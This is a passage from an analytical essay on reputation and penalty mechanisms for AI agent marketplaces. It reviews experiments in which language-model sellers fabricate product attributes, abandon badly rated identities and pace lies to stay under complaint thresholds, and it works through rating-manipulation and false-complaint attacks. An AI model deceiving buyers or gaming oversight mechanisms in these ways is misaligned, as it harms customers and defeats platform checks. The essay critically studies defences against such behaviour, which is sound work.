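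Cheap fake ratings also offset the penalty for lying. Suppose a seller with ten ratings of 100 lies and receives a zero. Its mean rating falls to 90.9, but nine fake ratings of 100 raise it to 95. Those nine ratings cost about 2.4 cents in total on Base, so a lie that gains the seller $2 is profitable even if the buyer always detects and reports it.

Lowering a rival's average rating can be easier than raising one's own. A zero is 90 points below the target of 90, whereas a score of 100 is only 10 points above it. An agent with ten ratings averaging 95 drops below 90 after one zero, but an agent with ten ratings averaging 85 needs five scores of 100 to reach 90. The actual registry is even more vulnerable because it accepts almost any number, including negative ones. Xiong and colleagues calculated that one rating of about −155,000 would reduce the most-rated agent's average, based on 1,552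 ratings, from 99.9 to zero. They did not show that anyone has carried out such an attack.

### Making false ratings expensive

Xiong and colleagues recommend using a fixed rating scale and replacing means with medians. Together, these changes prevent one absurd rating from ruining an agent's score. But a median does little against large numbers of inflated ratings. If an agent has ten ratings of 80, ten more at 100 raise both the median and the mean to 90, and an eleventh raises the median to 100.

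A cap on each reviewer's influence limits the effect of repeated ratings from one account, such as the 1,181 that one reviewer on Base gave to a single agent. But an attacker can open more accounts. Xiong and colleagues therefore suggest capping the combined influence of accounts that share a funder, and extending the ban on rating one's own agent to the whole group. Errors in tracing the funding would then reduce the influence of honest reviewers. For example, all the customers of one exchange might have to share a single cap.

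Allowing only paying buyers to leave ratings makes fake praise more expensive. A seller can still buy from itself through a second account, but it loses the platform's commission each time. If the platform takes 10% of an $8 sale, the nine ratings that repaired the score above cost $7.20 instead of 2.4 cents, which makes the $2 lie unprofitable. Attacking a rival costs more because the attacker pays the rival the full $8, though it receives the goods. A seller can keep the commission low by arranging very small purchases, which is another reason to weight ratings by the amount paid.

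The registry has to verify payments itself, for example through a signed proof, because a reviewer's word is not enough. On Base, 770 ratings came with a claimed proof of payment, and flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of them, the same share as for ratings without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that self-declared proof does not show whether a rating is genuine. However, 669 of the 770 ratings included a payment code, and in all but one case the money had gone through a single platform's escrow account, which holds a payment until the work is done. The reviewers may have staged the purchases or copied other people's codes, but they may also have been real customers whose accounts the platform had funded.

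### Limiting the money at risk

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) proposes limiting how much money buyers can have at risk, so that fake praise matters less. The system replaces the public score with a network of links, each of which records how much money one agent is willing to risk on another. A buyer can pay a seller only if chains of links with enough unused capacity connect them, and the payment reserves its amount along those chains. Good feedback frees that amount and adds a direct link from the buyer to the seller, worth as much as the purchase. Bad feedback permanently destroys the reserved capacity.

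Suppose the links from honest agents to a group of cheats add up to $20. Every payment from an honest buyer to the group must use those links, so honest buyers can never have more than $20 at risk with the group at one time. The cheats can't raise that limit by opening thousands of accounts and praising each other. In tests with up to 10,000 fake accounts, the amount at risk stayed constant, whereas it grew in proportion to the number of accounts under a simple rule that added up all positive feedback. The tests confirm that the software enforces the limit, which follows from the mathematics, but they do not show how real attackers would respond.

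New sellers start with no incoming links, but can buy capacity from designated honest agents called TrustRoots. A nonrefundable $8 fee buys $8 of capacity. In the running example, a seller that paid the fee, told one lie and left would earn $6, for a net loss of $2. An honest newcomer would recover the fee after two sales.

A seller can still profit by building up capacity before cheating. Each honest $8 sale to a new customer adds $8 of capacity, so after four of them a seller could cheat those four customers and one more, then re-enter. The four honest sales would earn $16 and the five dishonest ones $30, leaving $38 after the fee, while an established honest seller would earn $36 from nine sales. After only three honest sales, cheating would earn the same as staying honest. This calculation ignores discounting and assumes that customers look only at available capacity, not at complaints.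 Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee limits the risk at any one moment, not the total loss over time. The guarantee also depends on buyers noticing the fraud. If a buyer leaves no feedback before the deadline, the system frees the reserved capacity, and if a buyer is fooled into leaving good feedback, the seller's capacity increases. AgentValve is therefore of little help with credence qualities.

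Dishonest buyers could use bad feedback to destroy the trust that honest sellers depend on. They first have to gain links into the honest part of the network by paying honest sellers and leaving good feedback. If chains are limited to ten links, each dollar they pay can destroy at most $9 of capacity between honest agents. Zhang and colleagues note that a refund could return the dollar without removing the capacity it created, so the attack may cost much less than that.

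The protection also blocks many legitimate payments while the network is sparse. On a network of 1,055 agents that Zhang and colleagues built from Ethereum transactions, 44% of test payments could not be made by any route, and the loosest limits they report allowed only half. Nearly all payments went through on dense artificial networks. Approving a common payment costs roughly 4 to 21 cents at Ethereum prices, which is reasonable for a $100 purchase but not for the tiny payments typical of agents on Base.

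Someone also has to choose the TrustRoots, so the market still relies on some authority. That may be unavoidable. Hu and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that no useful reputation score can resist Sybil attacks if it treats all accounts alike. The proof doesn't apply to AgentValve, because it favours the TrustRoots, as Kamvar and colleagues' EigenTrust relied on a few users known in advance to be reliable.

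### Can an AI agent have a reputation?

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation is the wrong tool for language-model agents, however well a platform guards against fake reviews. Past ratings predict future conduct only if the agent stays much the same, and they deter misconduct only if a bad rating hurts someone who can change that conduct. An agent's operator can replace its model, prompt, tools or memory without changing its registered name. The operator can also copy the agent or run several different agents under one name. The model does not learn from a bad review because its weights stay fixed while it is in use. The agent's memory may store the review, but the operator can erase it.

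A dishonest operator could earn good ratings with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one, or replace a badly rated agent with an identical copy. Hu and colleagues propose cryptographic checks that tie an agent's identity to its exact configuration, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. They also propose continuous monitoring and automatic shutdown. But frequent resets would hurt honest sellers, since one that improved its model every month would face a newcomer's disadvantages each time and might never build a settled record.

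A marketplace can attach sanctions to the agent's principal, because the deterrence condition does not require software to feel or remember a punishment. The principal receives the profit, picks the model and writes the instructions, and in Erlei and Meub's experiment those instructions affected conduct far more than reputation did. A principal that loses sales because its agent lied has good reason to rewrite the instructions. Firms similarly keep their reputations when their staff change. Hu and colleagues answer that corporate reputation works only because shareholders, executives and employees bear the losses. That is true, but an agent's owner can also bear losses if it has something to lose.

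Hu and colleagues accept that operators can be held responsible for today's services. They expect this to become harder as agents hire other agents, because the blame may fall on a person who had little control over what happened. Eventually, some agents may have no principal. When an agent does have one, their argument weakens the case for using ratings to predict behavior more than the case for using them to penalize cheating. Old ratings are little help in predicting how a newly installed model will behave, but the owner who installed it can still lose business if it cheats.

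For this to work, the principal must not be able to discard its own name either. Friedman and Resnick designed a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, which a trusted intermediary issues only once to each person in a given community. The applicant effectively sends the new name in a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary checks who the applicant is and signs the outside, and the signature passes through to the paper within. The applicant can then prove that they have no other name in that community, and the intermediary never learns the name. In an agent marketplace, the identifier would have to belong to the principal and cover all of its agents, since a principal can run any number of them. A cheat could still set up another company or borrow someone else's identifier, but either would probably cost far more than $2.

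An agent without a principal could not get such an identifier. Hu and colleagues concede that large enough deposits could still make it unprofitable to create many identities, though they regard this as economic regulation rather than reputation.

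## Reputation penalties based on complaints

A platform that has tied an agent to its principal can penalise false claims, but it first has to find them. It rarely knows whether a jacket sold as waterproof actually is. It can count complaints, although some cheated buyers never complain and some satisfied ones complain by mistake. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty that uses only the complaint rate and the seller's current reputation, and tested it on simulated merchants run by language models.

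### How often merchants fabricated, and what it won them

Yang and colleagues built their markets from real catalogues covering 3,350 brands and 793,678 products. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of a product's true attributes, then wrote its own listing. An added attribute counted as a fabrication only if the full catalogue record did not support it, so correct guesses were not counted. Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash played the merchants.

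The merchants were instructed to list only attributes that the product had, but under competitive pressure they fabricated 63–80% of the attributes they added. Rewording the instruction rarely helped. The only rewording that made a large difference was a warning that false claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and a penalty. With this warning, GPT-4.1-mini fabricated 48% of its additions and Gemini 43%, but Gemma still fabricated 81% and Llama 72%.

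However, these merchants had contradictory instructions. One of the two pressure prompts made beating competitors the merchant's "ONLY objective". The other warned that leaving out any attribute a top rival listed would lose the sale, and ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could easily read as permission to ignore the honesty instruction. A seller's principal could write such a prompt, so the fabrication rates are useful, but they don't measure how these models behave when they are only asked to sell honestly. Fabrication was negligible when a merchant's product differed from its rivals'.

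Lying did win sales when buyers could not check the listings. Yang and colleagues showed the same four models, now acting as buyers, an honest listing and a copy padded with invented features. Llama chose the padded listing almost every time, and GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini did so at least 95% of the time. Gemma chose it 80% of the time with one invented feature and 90–99% with several. Because the models had no way to check any claim and their prompt told them to judge by the listed attributes and price, choosing the longer list was reasonable, and the result does not measure how gullible they are.

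### From complaints to a penalty

The simplest rule lowers a seller's reputation in proportion to its complaints. It also punishes honest sellers, because some of their customers complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues' rule, which they call CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty), is

*P* = *c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

Here *P* is the amount the platform subtracts from the seller's reputation, *r*. Reputation runs from 0 to 1, and the merchant sees it as a rating of up to five stars. *D* is the share of buyers who complained in the latest round, and only the excess above *τ*, an allowance for mistaken complaints, counts. The constant *c* sets the strength of the penalty, and *λ* sets how much harsher it is for trusted sellers. Each round, the platform also restores a fixed share of the reputation the seller has lost.

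The platform sets the allowance by taking the complaint rate of the sellers with the fewest complaints and adding a margin. It assumes that nearly all complaints against these sellers are mistakes. In the experiments, about 5% of satisfied buyers complained and the allowance was about 7.5%.

The penalty rises with reputation because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely. If 92% of misled buyers complain about a seller with no reputation but only 20% complain about one with five stars, the same lie produces 4.6 times as many complaints against the seller with no reputation. Setting *λ* to 3.6, the value in the experiments, makes the penalty for each excess complaint 4.6 times as large for the five-star seller.

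The table shows one round for two five-star sellers, using these numbers and *c* = 0.5. Each seller has 100 buyers, and the liar misleads half of its buyers.

| | Honest seller | Liar |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints from misled buyers | 0 | 10 |
| Mistaken complaints | 5 | 2.5 |
| Complaint rate, *D* | 5% | 12.5% |
| Excess over the allowance | 0 | 5% |
| Penalty, 0.5 × 4.6 × excess | 0 | 0.115 |
| New rating | 5.0 stars | 4.4 stars |

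Without the allowance, the honest seller would lose 0.115, the same amount the liar loses with it. A flat rule would penalize the liar two and a half times as much as the honest seller at any value of *c*, so a platform could not deter the liar without also penalizing the honest seller.

Whether lying is profitable depends on how quickly the seller's rating recovers. With the payoffs used so far, a seller of high-quality goods gains $2 from each of the 50 lies, or $100 in total. If sales fall in proportion to reputation, it then loses 11.5% of its $400 honest profit in the next round, which is $46, and smaller amounts after that. Suppose a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now. The losses then add up to about $218 if a tenth of the lost reputation returns each round, which makes lying unprofitable, but only $75 if half of it returns each round, which makes lying profitable.

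### How the rule compared with others

Yang and colleagues compared seven policies in markets of 30 merchants over five rounds, repeated with 30 different draws of products.

| Policy | What lowers a seller's reputation | Honest seller's sales retained |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Nothing | 100% |
| Flat penalty | Every complaint | 91% |
| Recency-weighted average | Every complaint, recent ones most | 96% |
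| Beta score | The share of bad outcomes in the whole record | 96% |
| Change detection | A running total of excess complaints, once it passes a threshold | 96% |
| CARP without the allowance | Every complaint, more for trusted sellers | 89% |
| CARP | Complaints above the allowance, more for trusted sellers | 100% |

Each policy was judged by the share of buyers misled plus the share of sales that honest sellers lost to mistaken complaints. CARP had the lowest total with all four models. However, every merchant in this comparison also received a note after its reputation fell. These notes had a large effect, so the result does not show how well CARP works alone.

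Honest sellers kept all their sales largely because Yang and colleagues set the allowance above the rate of mistaken complaints in their simulation, which generated complaints with a formula. In a real market, small sellers would sometimes exceed the allowance by bad luck. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain at random, an honest seller with 40 sales a round will exceed a 7.5% allowance about one round in seven, compared with about one in a hundred for a seller with 400 sales. The platform could give small sellers a larger allowance, but that would also let dishonest ones cheat more without being penalized.

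### Lies that stay under the allowance

A seller that keeps its complaint rate just below the allowance pays no penalty at all. If a share *p* of misled buyers complain and a share *e* of satisfied buyers do, the seller can mislead a fraction

(*τ* − *e*)/(*p* − *e*)

of its buyers without consequence. Yang and colleagues put the harm from this strategy at 2.3% in their base case, rising to 8.8% if only 30% of misled buyers complain and to 12.5% if the rate of mistaken complaints quadruples to 20%.

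The 2.3% figure holds only if nearly every misled buyer complains. That assumption conflicts with the reason for making penalties rise with reputation. If only 20% of misled buyers complain about a five-star seller, that seller can mislead one buyer in six. On 100 sales, those lies earn the seller an extra $33 a round indefinitely. Raising *λ* doesn't prevent this, because the excess it multiplies is zero.

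The idea that misled buyers complain less about high-reputation sellers is itself an assumption. The platform cannot estimate the size of this effect from complaints, because it never learns which buyers were misled but didn't complain. Yang and colleagues found similar values of *λ* and *τ* by trying many combinations, but their simulation already included the assumption. Auditing a random sample of sales could provide an estimate.

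If fewer than 7.5% of misled buyers complain, a seller can lie to every customer and stay within the allowance. Complaint rates are sometimes that low. In surveys sponsored by the US Federal Trade Commission, 43% of people who had paid for something that never arrived complained to the seller or manufacturer, but only 6% of victims of fraudulent computer repairs did (Anderson, 2021, *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*). Official complaints are even rarer. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, studied five fraud cases with average losses of roughly $30 to $110 and found between 0.35 and 7.3 complaints per 1,000 victims in a database that US agencies and consumer groups share. A marketplace can make complaining much easier by putting a button beside each order, but buyers who never discover the lie won't report it. Yang and colleagues describe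 product attributes as credence qualities, yet their penalty works only when buyers eventually discover the lie.

Large platforms already allow sellers some complaints. Amazon's *Order defect rate* requires sellers to keep the share of orders with negative feedback, upheld refund claims or certain card disputes below 1% over 60 days, or risk losing selling privileges. If one cheated buyer in ten lodged a complaint that counted, a seller with no other complaints could cheat almost a tenth of its customers and stay under the limit. Because Amazon publishes the limit, a seller agent wouldn't need trial and error to find it.

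Yang and colleagues also tested merchants that had to find the limit themselves, telling the models to stay just below the complaint rate that carried no penalty without giving the figure. The models far exceeded it, fabricating 47–77% of their additions, and their reputations collapsed. Harm to buyers was still 24–35% under CARP. The recency-weighted and Beta rules did about as well, while harm under change detection was 52–71%. This is weak evidence that the allowance is safe, because an agent could learn the limit if it had more rounds to practise or if its principal tuned it on sales data.

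Rivals can also exploit a complaint-based rule by filing false complaints. A British merchant says a competitor used coordinated buyer accounts, refund requests and counterfeit complaints to get the merchant's Amazon account deactivated in under three weeks, according to PPC Land's *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing*. CARP would make well-rated sellers the best targets, since it penalizes them the most for each complaint above the allowance.

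Yang and colleagues left colluding sellers for future work. Collusion could corrupt the allowance, because if enough sellers lie at a similar rate, even the lowest complaint rates rise and the platform mistakes them for background noise. The estimate works only while nearly honest sellers are the largest group, a condition that may be hard to meet in a market where models invent most of what they add.

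### Why the penalty needed a note

A penalty can protect buyers by sending them to other sellers or by persuading the seller to stop lying. To test whether merchants changed their behavior, Yang and colleagues ran 30 merchants for six rounds with different combinations of a penalty and a note in the merchant's prompt. The note, called SPARC (Self-Penalty-Aware Reflective Correction), appeared only after the merchant's reputation had fallen. It told the merchant that "whatever you CHANGED in your last listing is hurting you" and instructed it to reverse that change, without mentioning honesty. A second version stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run to keep the merchant from lying again once its rating recovered.

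Any prompt to reflect might make a merchant more careful, so Yang and colleagues also wrote a placebo of similar length that asked the merchant to review the organisation and wording of its listings. They inserted it at the same moments as the real note. The table shows the results for the versions that stayed in the prompt.

| Penalty | Note | Effect on fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Starting point |
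| None | Placebo | Almost no change |
| CARP | Placebo | Almost no further change |
| CARP | SPARC | Down 57 and 62 percentage points in Gemma and Llama, and 17 and 34 in the other two models |

Merchants in the third row kept fabricating even though they could see their ratings and sales falling and their prompt said that sales depended on reputation. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) similarly found in *Guardrails Between Agents* that sanctions did not change the behavior of offending Grok agents in a simulated town, although they designed the preventive system they recommend instead.

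Merchants still fabricated about half of their additions when the prompt stated every round that unsupported claims cause complaints and drive buyers away, even though they often gave this as a reason to correct themselves. With SPARC, the rate fell to between 6% and 31%. The version without memory worked only briefly, and merchants started lying again as their ratings recovered.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, since the merchants stopped lying once it reduced their sales. But the note also blamed the lost sales on the merchant's last change and told the merchant to undo it, and the lasting version warned that restoring the change would reduce sales again. The merchants may have just been following instructions. The experiment lacks a condition that could distinguish these explanations, in which merchants receive the SPARC note although no penalty has reduced their sales.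 If fabrication fell just as far there, the penalty would contribute to honesty only by determining when the note appears.

### Would newer models need it?

The four models in these experiments are much weaker than the strongest of late 2026, and newer models do not all behave alike. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had five newer models write descriptions of real data-collection tools and told them only to get their tool chosen more often. For the Amazon tools, the vendors' original descriptions averaged about 0.5 claims that the tool's sample output did not support. After 19 rounds of rewriting, the average was at most 0.8 for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but 4.7 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In shorter runs, adding one sentence that asked for accurate claims cut Gemini's average from 3.9 to 0.8. So honesty instructions can work, at least when the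 rest of the prompt does not undermine them.

A dishonest principal can make some models much more deceptive. In *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a simulated second-hand market, GPT-5.4 tried to overstate an item's condition twice under ordinary instructions and 677 times when prompted to exploit other traders. The newer GPT-5.5 tried four times under ordinary instructions and three times under the exploitative prompt. A platform cannot count on every seller using a model that resists such instructions, so it still needs a penalty that works on sellers whose models follow them.

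### Sellers that the platform does not control

Yang and colleagues could insert SPARC into the merchants' prompts because they ran the merchants. A platform that hosts its sellers' agents could do the same, but in an open marketplace each agent's principal writes the prompt and can leave SPARC out. The platform could send the advice as a message instead, but it has little authority to give orders to someone else's agent. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes how instructions are ranked by authority, with OpenAI, developers and users among the sources. An early version of the specification, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, told models to treat instructions inside tool outputs as information only, which is sensible because otherwise a rival could also send an agent orders.

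A marketplace could instead make the note a condition of entry. Under Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026*, outside agents must identify themselves as automated, follow an Agent Policy and stop using the service if Amazon asks. But it is harder for a platform to detect that a principal has deleted two sentences from a private prompt than to see whether an agent has left.

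CARP can still limit the damage from such sellers by lowering their ratings, as long as buyers avoid badly rated sellers. Yang and colleagues programmed the buyers in their simulation to do so, but the GPT-5.1 consumers in Erlei and Meub's experiment kept returning to experts who had cheated them.

If lower ratings do reduce sales, the principal has its own reason to make the agent respond to them, and the platform doesn't need to supply a note. The principal could add a reminder like SPARC or train the agent on long-run profit. But the most profitable strategy under CARP is to keep lying at a rate just below the allowance, and a principal that writes its own note can tell the agent to do that.

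## Claims backed by a forfeitable deposit

A warrant is a deposit that a seller attaches to one claim and loses if someone shows the claim to be false. This loss is more direct than a complaint-based penalty, which costs the seller money only if complaints exceed the allowance and buyers then avoid the seller because of its low rating.

The economist Marshall Van Alstyne (2020), in *Proposal*, suggested such deposits for advertisements on social media. Van Alstyne (2023), in *Free Speech, Platforms, and the Fake News Problem*, extended the idea to factual claims in general. In a marketplace, it would work like this:

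1. The seller makes a claim and leaves a deposit with the platform for a limited time. The listing shows buyers that the claim has a warrant.
2. Anyone who thinks the claim is false can challenge it by paying a fee, which covers the cost of a check.
3. A jury, an expert or a program checks the claim.
4. If the claim is false, the challenger receives the deposit. If it is true, or nobody challenges it in time, the seller gets the deposit back.

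Lei and colleagues set the deposit for a claim of high quality at $8. Only the item's buyer can challenge the claim, for a fee of $1. With the payoffs used so far, a warranted sale can end in four ways.

| Warranted claim of high quality | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| True, not challenged | $4 | $4 |
| True, challenged | $4 | $3 |
| False, not challenged | $6 | −$4 |
| False, challenged | −$2 | $3 |

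The $8 is the difference between the $12 item the buyer expected and the $4 item that arrived, so a successful challenge compensates the buyer for the whole loss apart from the fee.

If every lie is successfully challenged, each one costs the seller $2. If only a share *p* of lies are, a lie earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average. As with any $8 penalty, lying stops paying when *p* reaches 25% for a seller that could have made the good item, 62.5% for one that has only the poor item, and 75% for one whose only alternative is to sell nothing. Lei and colleagues derive the 25% threshold in an appendix.

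These thresholds are harder to reach than they look, because several things must happen before a lying seller loses its deposit. Suppose 80% of cheated buyers notice the lie, 80% of those challenge it, and the checker gets 90% of cases right. Then *p* is 58%, which is enough to deter a seller that could have made the good item, but not one that has only the poor item to sell.

Unlike a bad rating, a lost deposit hurts a seller that has no future sales or is about to change its name. But the deposit has to grow with the number of sales it covers. A single $8 deposit on a listing that sells to 100 people would do little to deter a lie worth $200. Van Alstyne proposes scaling the deposit with the size of the audience and raising it for anyone who keeps losing challenges. Raising it for repeat losers works only if they cannot return under a new name.

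### Why a deposit can be informative

The deposit may also help buyers before anyone challenges the seller's claim. Van Alstyne draws on the economics of signalling, which studies actions that are easy for honest or capable people and hard for everyone else. An honest seller expects to get its deposit back, so the warrant costs it almost nothing, while a liar expects to lose the deposit and will not want to offer one. Buyers can therefore learn something from whether a seller offers a deposit, even if they know nothing about the product.

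The result is a separating equilibrium, in which honest and dishonest sellers choose different actions and nobody gains by switching. Lei and colleagues show that one exists with the payoffs above. Sellers attach warrants to true claims of high quality. Buyers accept those claims and buy anything advertised as low quality, but they refuse unwarranted claims of high quality and challenge every warranted lie. A seller that warrants a lie then loses $2. One that lies without a warrant finds no buyer and wastes the $2 it spent on the item. An honest seller of high-quality goods would also find no buyer without a warrant, so it includes one. High-quality goods sell again, and the market avoids the collapse that Akerlof described.

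The warrant costs honest sellers a little interest. At 10% a year, tying up $8 for 30 days costs about 7 cents, which is small beside a $4 profit.

A bigger problem arises if buyers rarely discover lies. If one warranted lie in ten leads to a successful challenge, the lie earns $5.20 on average, more than the honest sale, and the warrant makes it more convincing. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, makes the same point about news, that listeners may find a falsely warranted claim more credible until somebody challenges it. For credence qualities, warrants could therefore help liars more than buyers unless someone other than the buyer checks the claims.

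### How people responded to warrants

In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) tested warrants with 250 human participants over about 5,000 rounds of product sales. They report that AI sellers deceived buyers and that deposits limited the deception. Lei and colleagues, who include Mehta, describe the sellers as language models selling to human buyers, and report that warrants also raised honest sellers' profits.

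*Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper also by Mehta's team, describes an experiment with the same number of participants and 5,208 rounds, but with seven scripted bots as the sellers. One bot always sold good items with a warrant, one always cheated, and another stayed honest until the last round. If the two papers describe the same experiment, the experiment cannot show that a deposit makes a language model more honest, because scripts determined the sellers' behavior.

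The working paper is still useful evidence about buyers. Participants played up to seven rounds and chose up to three of seven products in each. Half saw only prices and ratings. The other half also saw which products had warrants, and these cost 12 instead of 10. The table shows the estimated sales of a product whose seller had as many good ratings as bad ones.

| Product | Units sold per round |
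|---|---|
| In the market without warrants | 0.37 |
| In the market with warrants, but unwarranted | 0.19 |
| In the market with warrants, and warranted | 0.49 |

People bought warranted products despite the higher price and bought only half as many unwarranted ones as people in the other market did. This is roughly what the signalling argument predicts. It also means much of the advantage of a warrant came at the expense of sellers without one.

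In the working paper, having a warrant was worth nearly twice as much as having one more good rating. The paper's claim that warrants provide nearly twice the economic value of reputation refers to this comparison. An established seller would soon collect two good ratings anyway, so warrants are most valuable to newcomers. An honest newcomer gets its deposit back, whereas it would never recover an entry fee.

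Buyers were worse off in the market with warrants. They had the same budget but paid 20% more for warranted products, and total sales fell by 11.4%. Some buyers challenged true claims in the hope of winning the deposit, and lost their fee. Mehta's team had set the higher price, so buyers might do better in a market where sellers compete on price. The working paper also reports fewer false claims in the market with warrants, but according to a note in the draft, this result still needs statistical testing.

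There is better evidence that deposits change what people themselves say. *Truth warrants*, a Boston University dissertation, reports three large studies in which warrants improved the quality of the news people shared. Participants also became less inclined to share false news when doing so was rewarding and nobody held them to account.

### When agents are on both sides

Lei and colleagues replaced the human participants with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which played both buyers and sellers in a simulated market. They told the sellers that their sole objective was to maximize total profit, and ran each condition five times.

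The first experiment tested whether sellers would exploit the weaknesses of ratings. In a market with only ratings, each seller answered five multiple-choice questions every round, and its answers were not stored in its memory.

| Weakness | What the seller could choose to do | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Sell low quality in the final round | 100% |
| Re-entry | Abandon a badly rated identity | 63.4% |
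| Initial window | Sell low quality before buyers have any ratings to see | 43.4% |
| Value imbalance | Cut prices to collect good ratings quickly | 23.2% |
| Reputation lag | Act dishonestly before new ratings appear | 16.2% |

These are stated intentions in answer to hypothetical questions. The re-entry question was worded as if the seller had many bad reviews because of past fraud, whether or not that was true. The price-cut question described something sellers couldn't do, since the platform set all prices. The wording probably affected the answers too. Only the exploitative answer for reputation lag contained the word "dishonestly", and the fewest sellers chose it. But sellers did act on some of these intentions. They took a new identity 10.6 times per run, or about once each, and 26% of the items they listed were low-quality goods advertised as high-quality.

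Lei and colleagues then compared ratings alone with ratings plus warrants.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality items sold as high | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| High-quality items sold as high | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The share of sellers' claims of high quality that were false fell from 17% to 4%, and buyers and sellers both earned more. Lei and colleagues conclude that enforcement changed how the sellers reasoned, because their written reasoning shifted from repairing damaged reputations to planning quality and advertising truthfully.

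But no seller seems to have lost a deposit. Sellers earned the full $6 on each of the 14 remaining lies, or $84 in total, and the buyers' total is exactly what it would have been without any challenges. Either these lies had no warrants or buyers did not challenge them.

The payoffs alone cannot explain why lying fell. The buyers bought every item, with or without a warrant, so a seller could have lied without one and kept the full $6. Lei and colleagues note that a rational seller would have done this. The GPT-4o sellers may have assumed that buyers would prefer warranted goods, which would be sensible in most markets. Or they may have responded to their instructions, which in this condition described what happens to honest and misleading sellers. A market with the same instructions but no real deposits would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

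The amount of lying also varied a lot between experiments that used ratings alone. In the runs with the five questions, sellers listed 131.6 fakes on average, nearly three times the 45.8 in the main comparison. In a third set of runs, Lei and colleagues let sellers communicate and posted messages about financial trouble in their shared channel.

| Message to sellers | Fakes sold, ratings only | Fakes sold, ratings and warrants |
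|---|---|---|
| Platform fees have risen | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A loan payment is due | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Competitors have cut prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

These sellers sold fewer fakes with ratings alone than the sellers in the main comparison did with warrants. The messages, or the chance to communicate, may have mattered as much as the deposits.

Warrants had little effect in the price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that thin profit margins make honesty less attractive, but the message did not change anyone's margin, because the platform's prices stayed fixed. The number of fakes also varied so much between runs that the weak result could be due to chance. A real price war need not weaken a warrant. If the price of high-quality goods fell from $8 to $6.40, profits from honesty and from lying would both fall by $1.60. Lying would still earn $2 more than honesty, and an $8 deposit would still deter it at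 25%.

All of these results come from one old model. A stronger agent told to maximize profit may notice sooner that lies with no deposit behind them sell just as well.

### Claims that escape the deposit

The simplest way around a warrant is to leave it off the claim that matters. A vendor of sign-in software could back its claims about price and features with a deposit, but not its claims about how it handles customer data. The listing would still display a warrant, and a careless buyer might trust every claim in the listing.

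One answer is for buyers to ignore any claim that has no warrant. The human buyers in the experiment with scripted sellers partly did this, but the GPT-4o buyers did not. A platform could do it for them by ignoring attributes without a warrant when it ranks products, or by requiring a deposit for any claim that raises the price. Van Alstyne wants warrants to be voluntary because the original proposal concerns free speech, but a marketplace has more freedom to set conditions for its sellers.

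Voluntary warrants also have to become common before buyers can infer much from their absence. *Truth Seal Corp. Obituary* (Hayes-Roth, 2013) announced the end of a company created in 2011 to make truth-telling profitable, so the idea's appeal does not guarantee that anyone will adopt it.

A seller can also attach a deposit to a claim that nobody can disprove. One of the trained models in El and Zou's experiment advertised "high-quality materials", which might mislead a customer but is not demonstrably false. Another AEI commentary gives the example "A lot of people are saying this is the best blog post ever", and enough people may be saying so to make it technically true.

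Van Alstyne's rules exclude opinions and require warranted claims to be verifiable. A platform could apply them by offering warrants only for claims in a fixed form that includes a number and a test. For example, a vendor could warrant that its service will be available 99.9% of the time over the next 30 days, as measured by a named monitoring company, but not that the service is "reliable". Some cases would still be borderline, but Van Alstyne answers that this is true of every useful rule, and that the rules should be compared with how well the existing system handles such cases. This is reasonable, though some important qualities, such as whether a piece of advice was sensible, may never fit into a fixed form.

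### False challenges and biased checkers

A deposit also gives other people a reason to lie. With an $8 prize and a $1 fee, a challenge is profitable if the chance of winning exceeds one in eight. If the checker wrongly rejects more than one in eight true claims, challenging every claim is profitable, whether the claim is true or false.

Van Alstyne's defence is the challenger's non-refundable fee. Raising it to $4 would make a challenge worthwhile only if the chance of winning exceeded 50%. A buyer with clear proof would still gain $4, but one who was 40% sure of having been cheated would not challenge. The fee must also cover the cost of checking the claim, which limits the use of warrants on cheap goods. No human expert will inspect an $8 item for $1, though a program can test a data feed for a few cents.

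A rival might pay for hopeless challenges to keep a competitor's deposits tied up. Quick decisions would limit the damage, and so would a rule against challenging the same claim again without new evidence.

If anyone may challenge a claim, a lying seller can use a second account to challenge its own claim before the buyer does, and recover its $8 for a $1 fee. Lei and colleagues' rule that only the buyer may challenge prevents this, as long as each item has its own deposit.

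Forfeitable deposits work only if the checker is honest. Both Lei and colleagues and Mehta's team avoided this problem by having software that knew each item's true quality decide the challenges. In a real market, a platform that earns commission from large sellers would have a reason to favor them. Van Alstyne would have one body define what counts as false, independent fact-checkers or randomly chosen jurors decide each case, and the platform only move the money.

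### Sellers who cannot afford the deposit

A refundable deposit can push an honest seller out of the high-quality market if the seller is short of cash. Making four high-quality items costs $16, and warranting them ties up another $32 in deposits. A seller with $48 can do this and earn $16. A seller with only $18 can make and warrant one high-quality item and spend the remaining $6 on three low-quality ones. That earns $7, less than the $9 it would earn by making nine low-quality items and selling them honestly.

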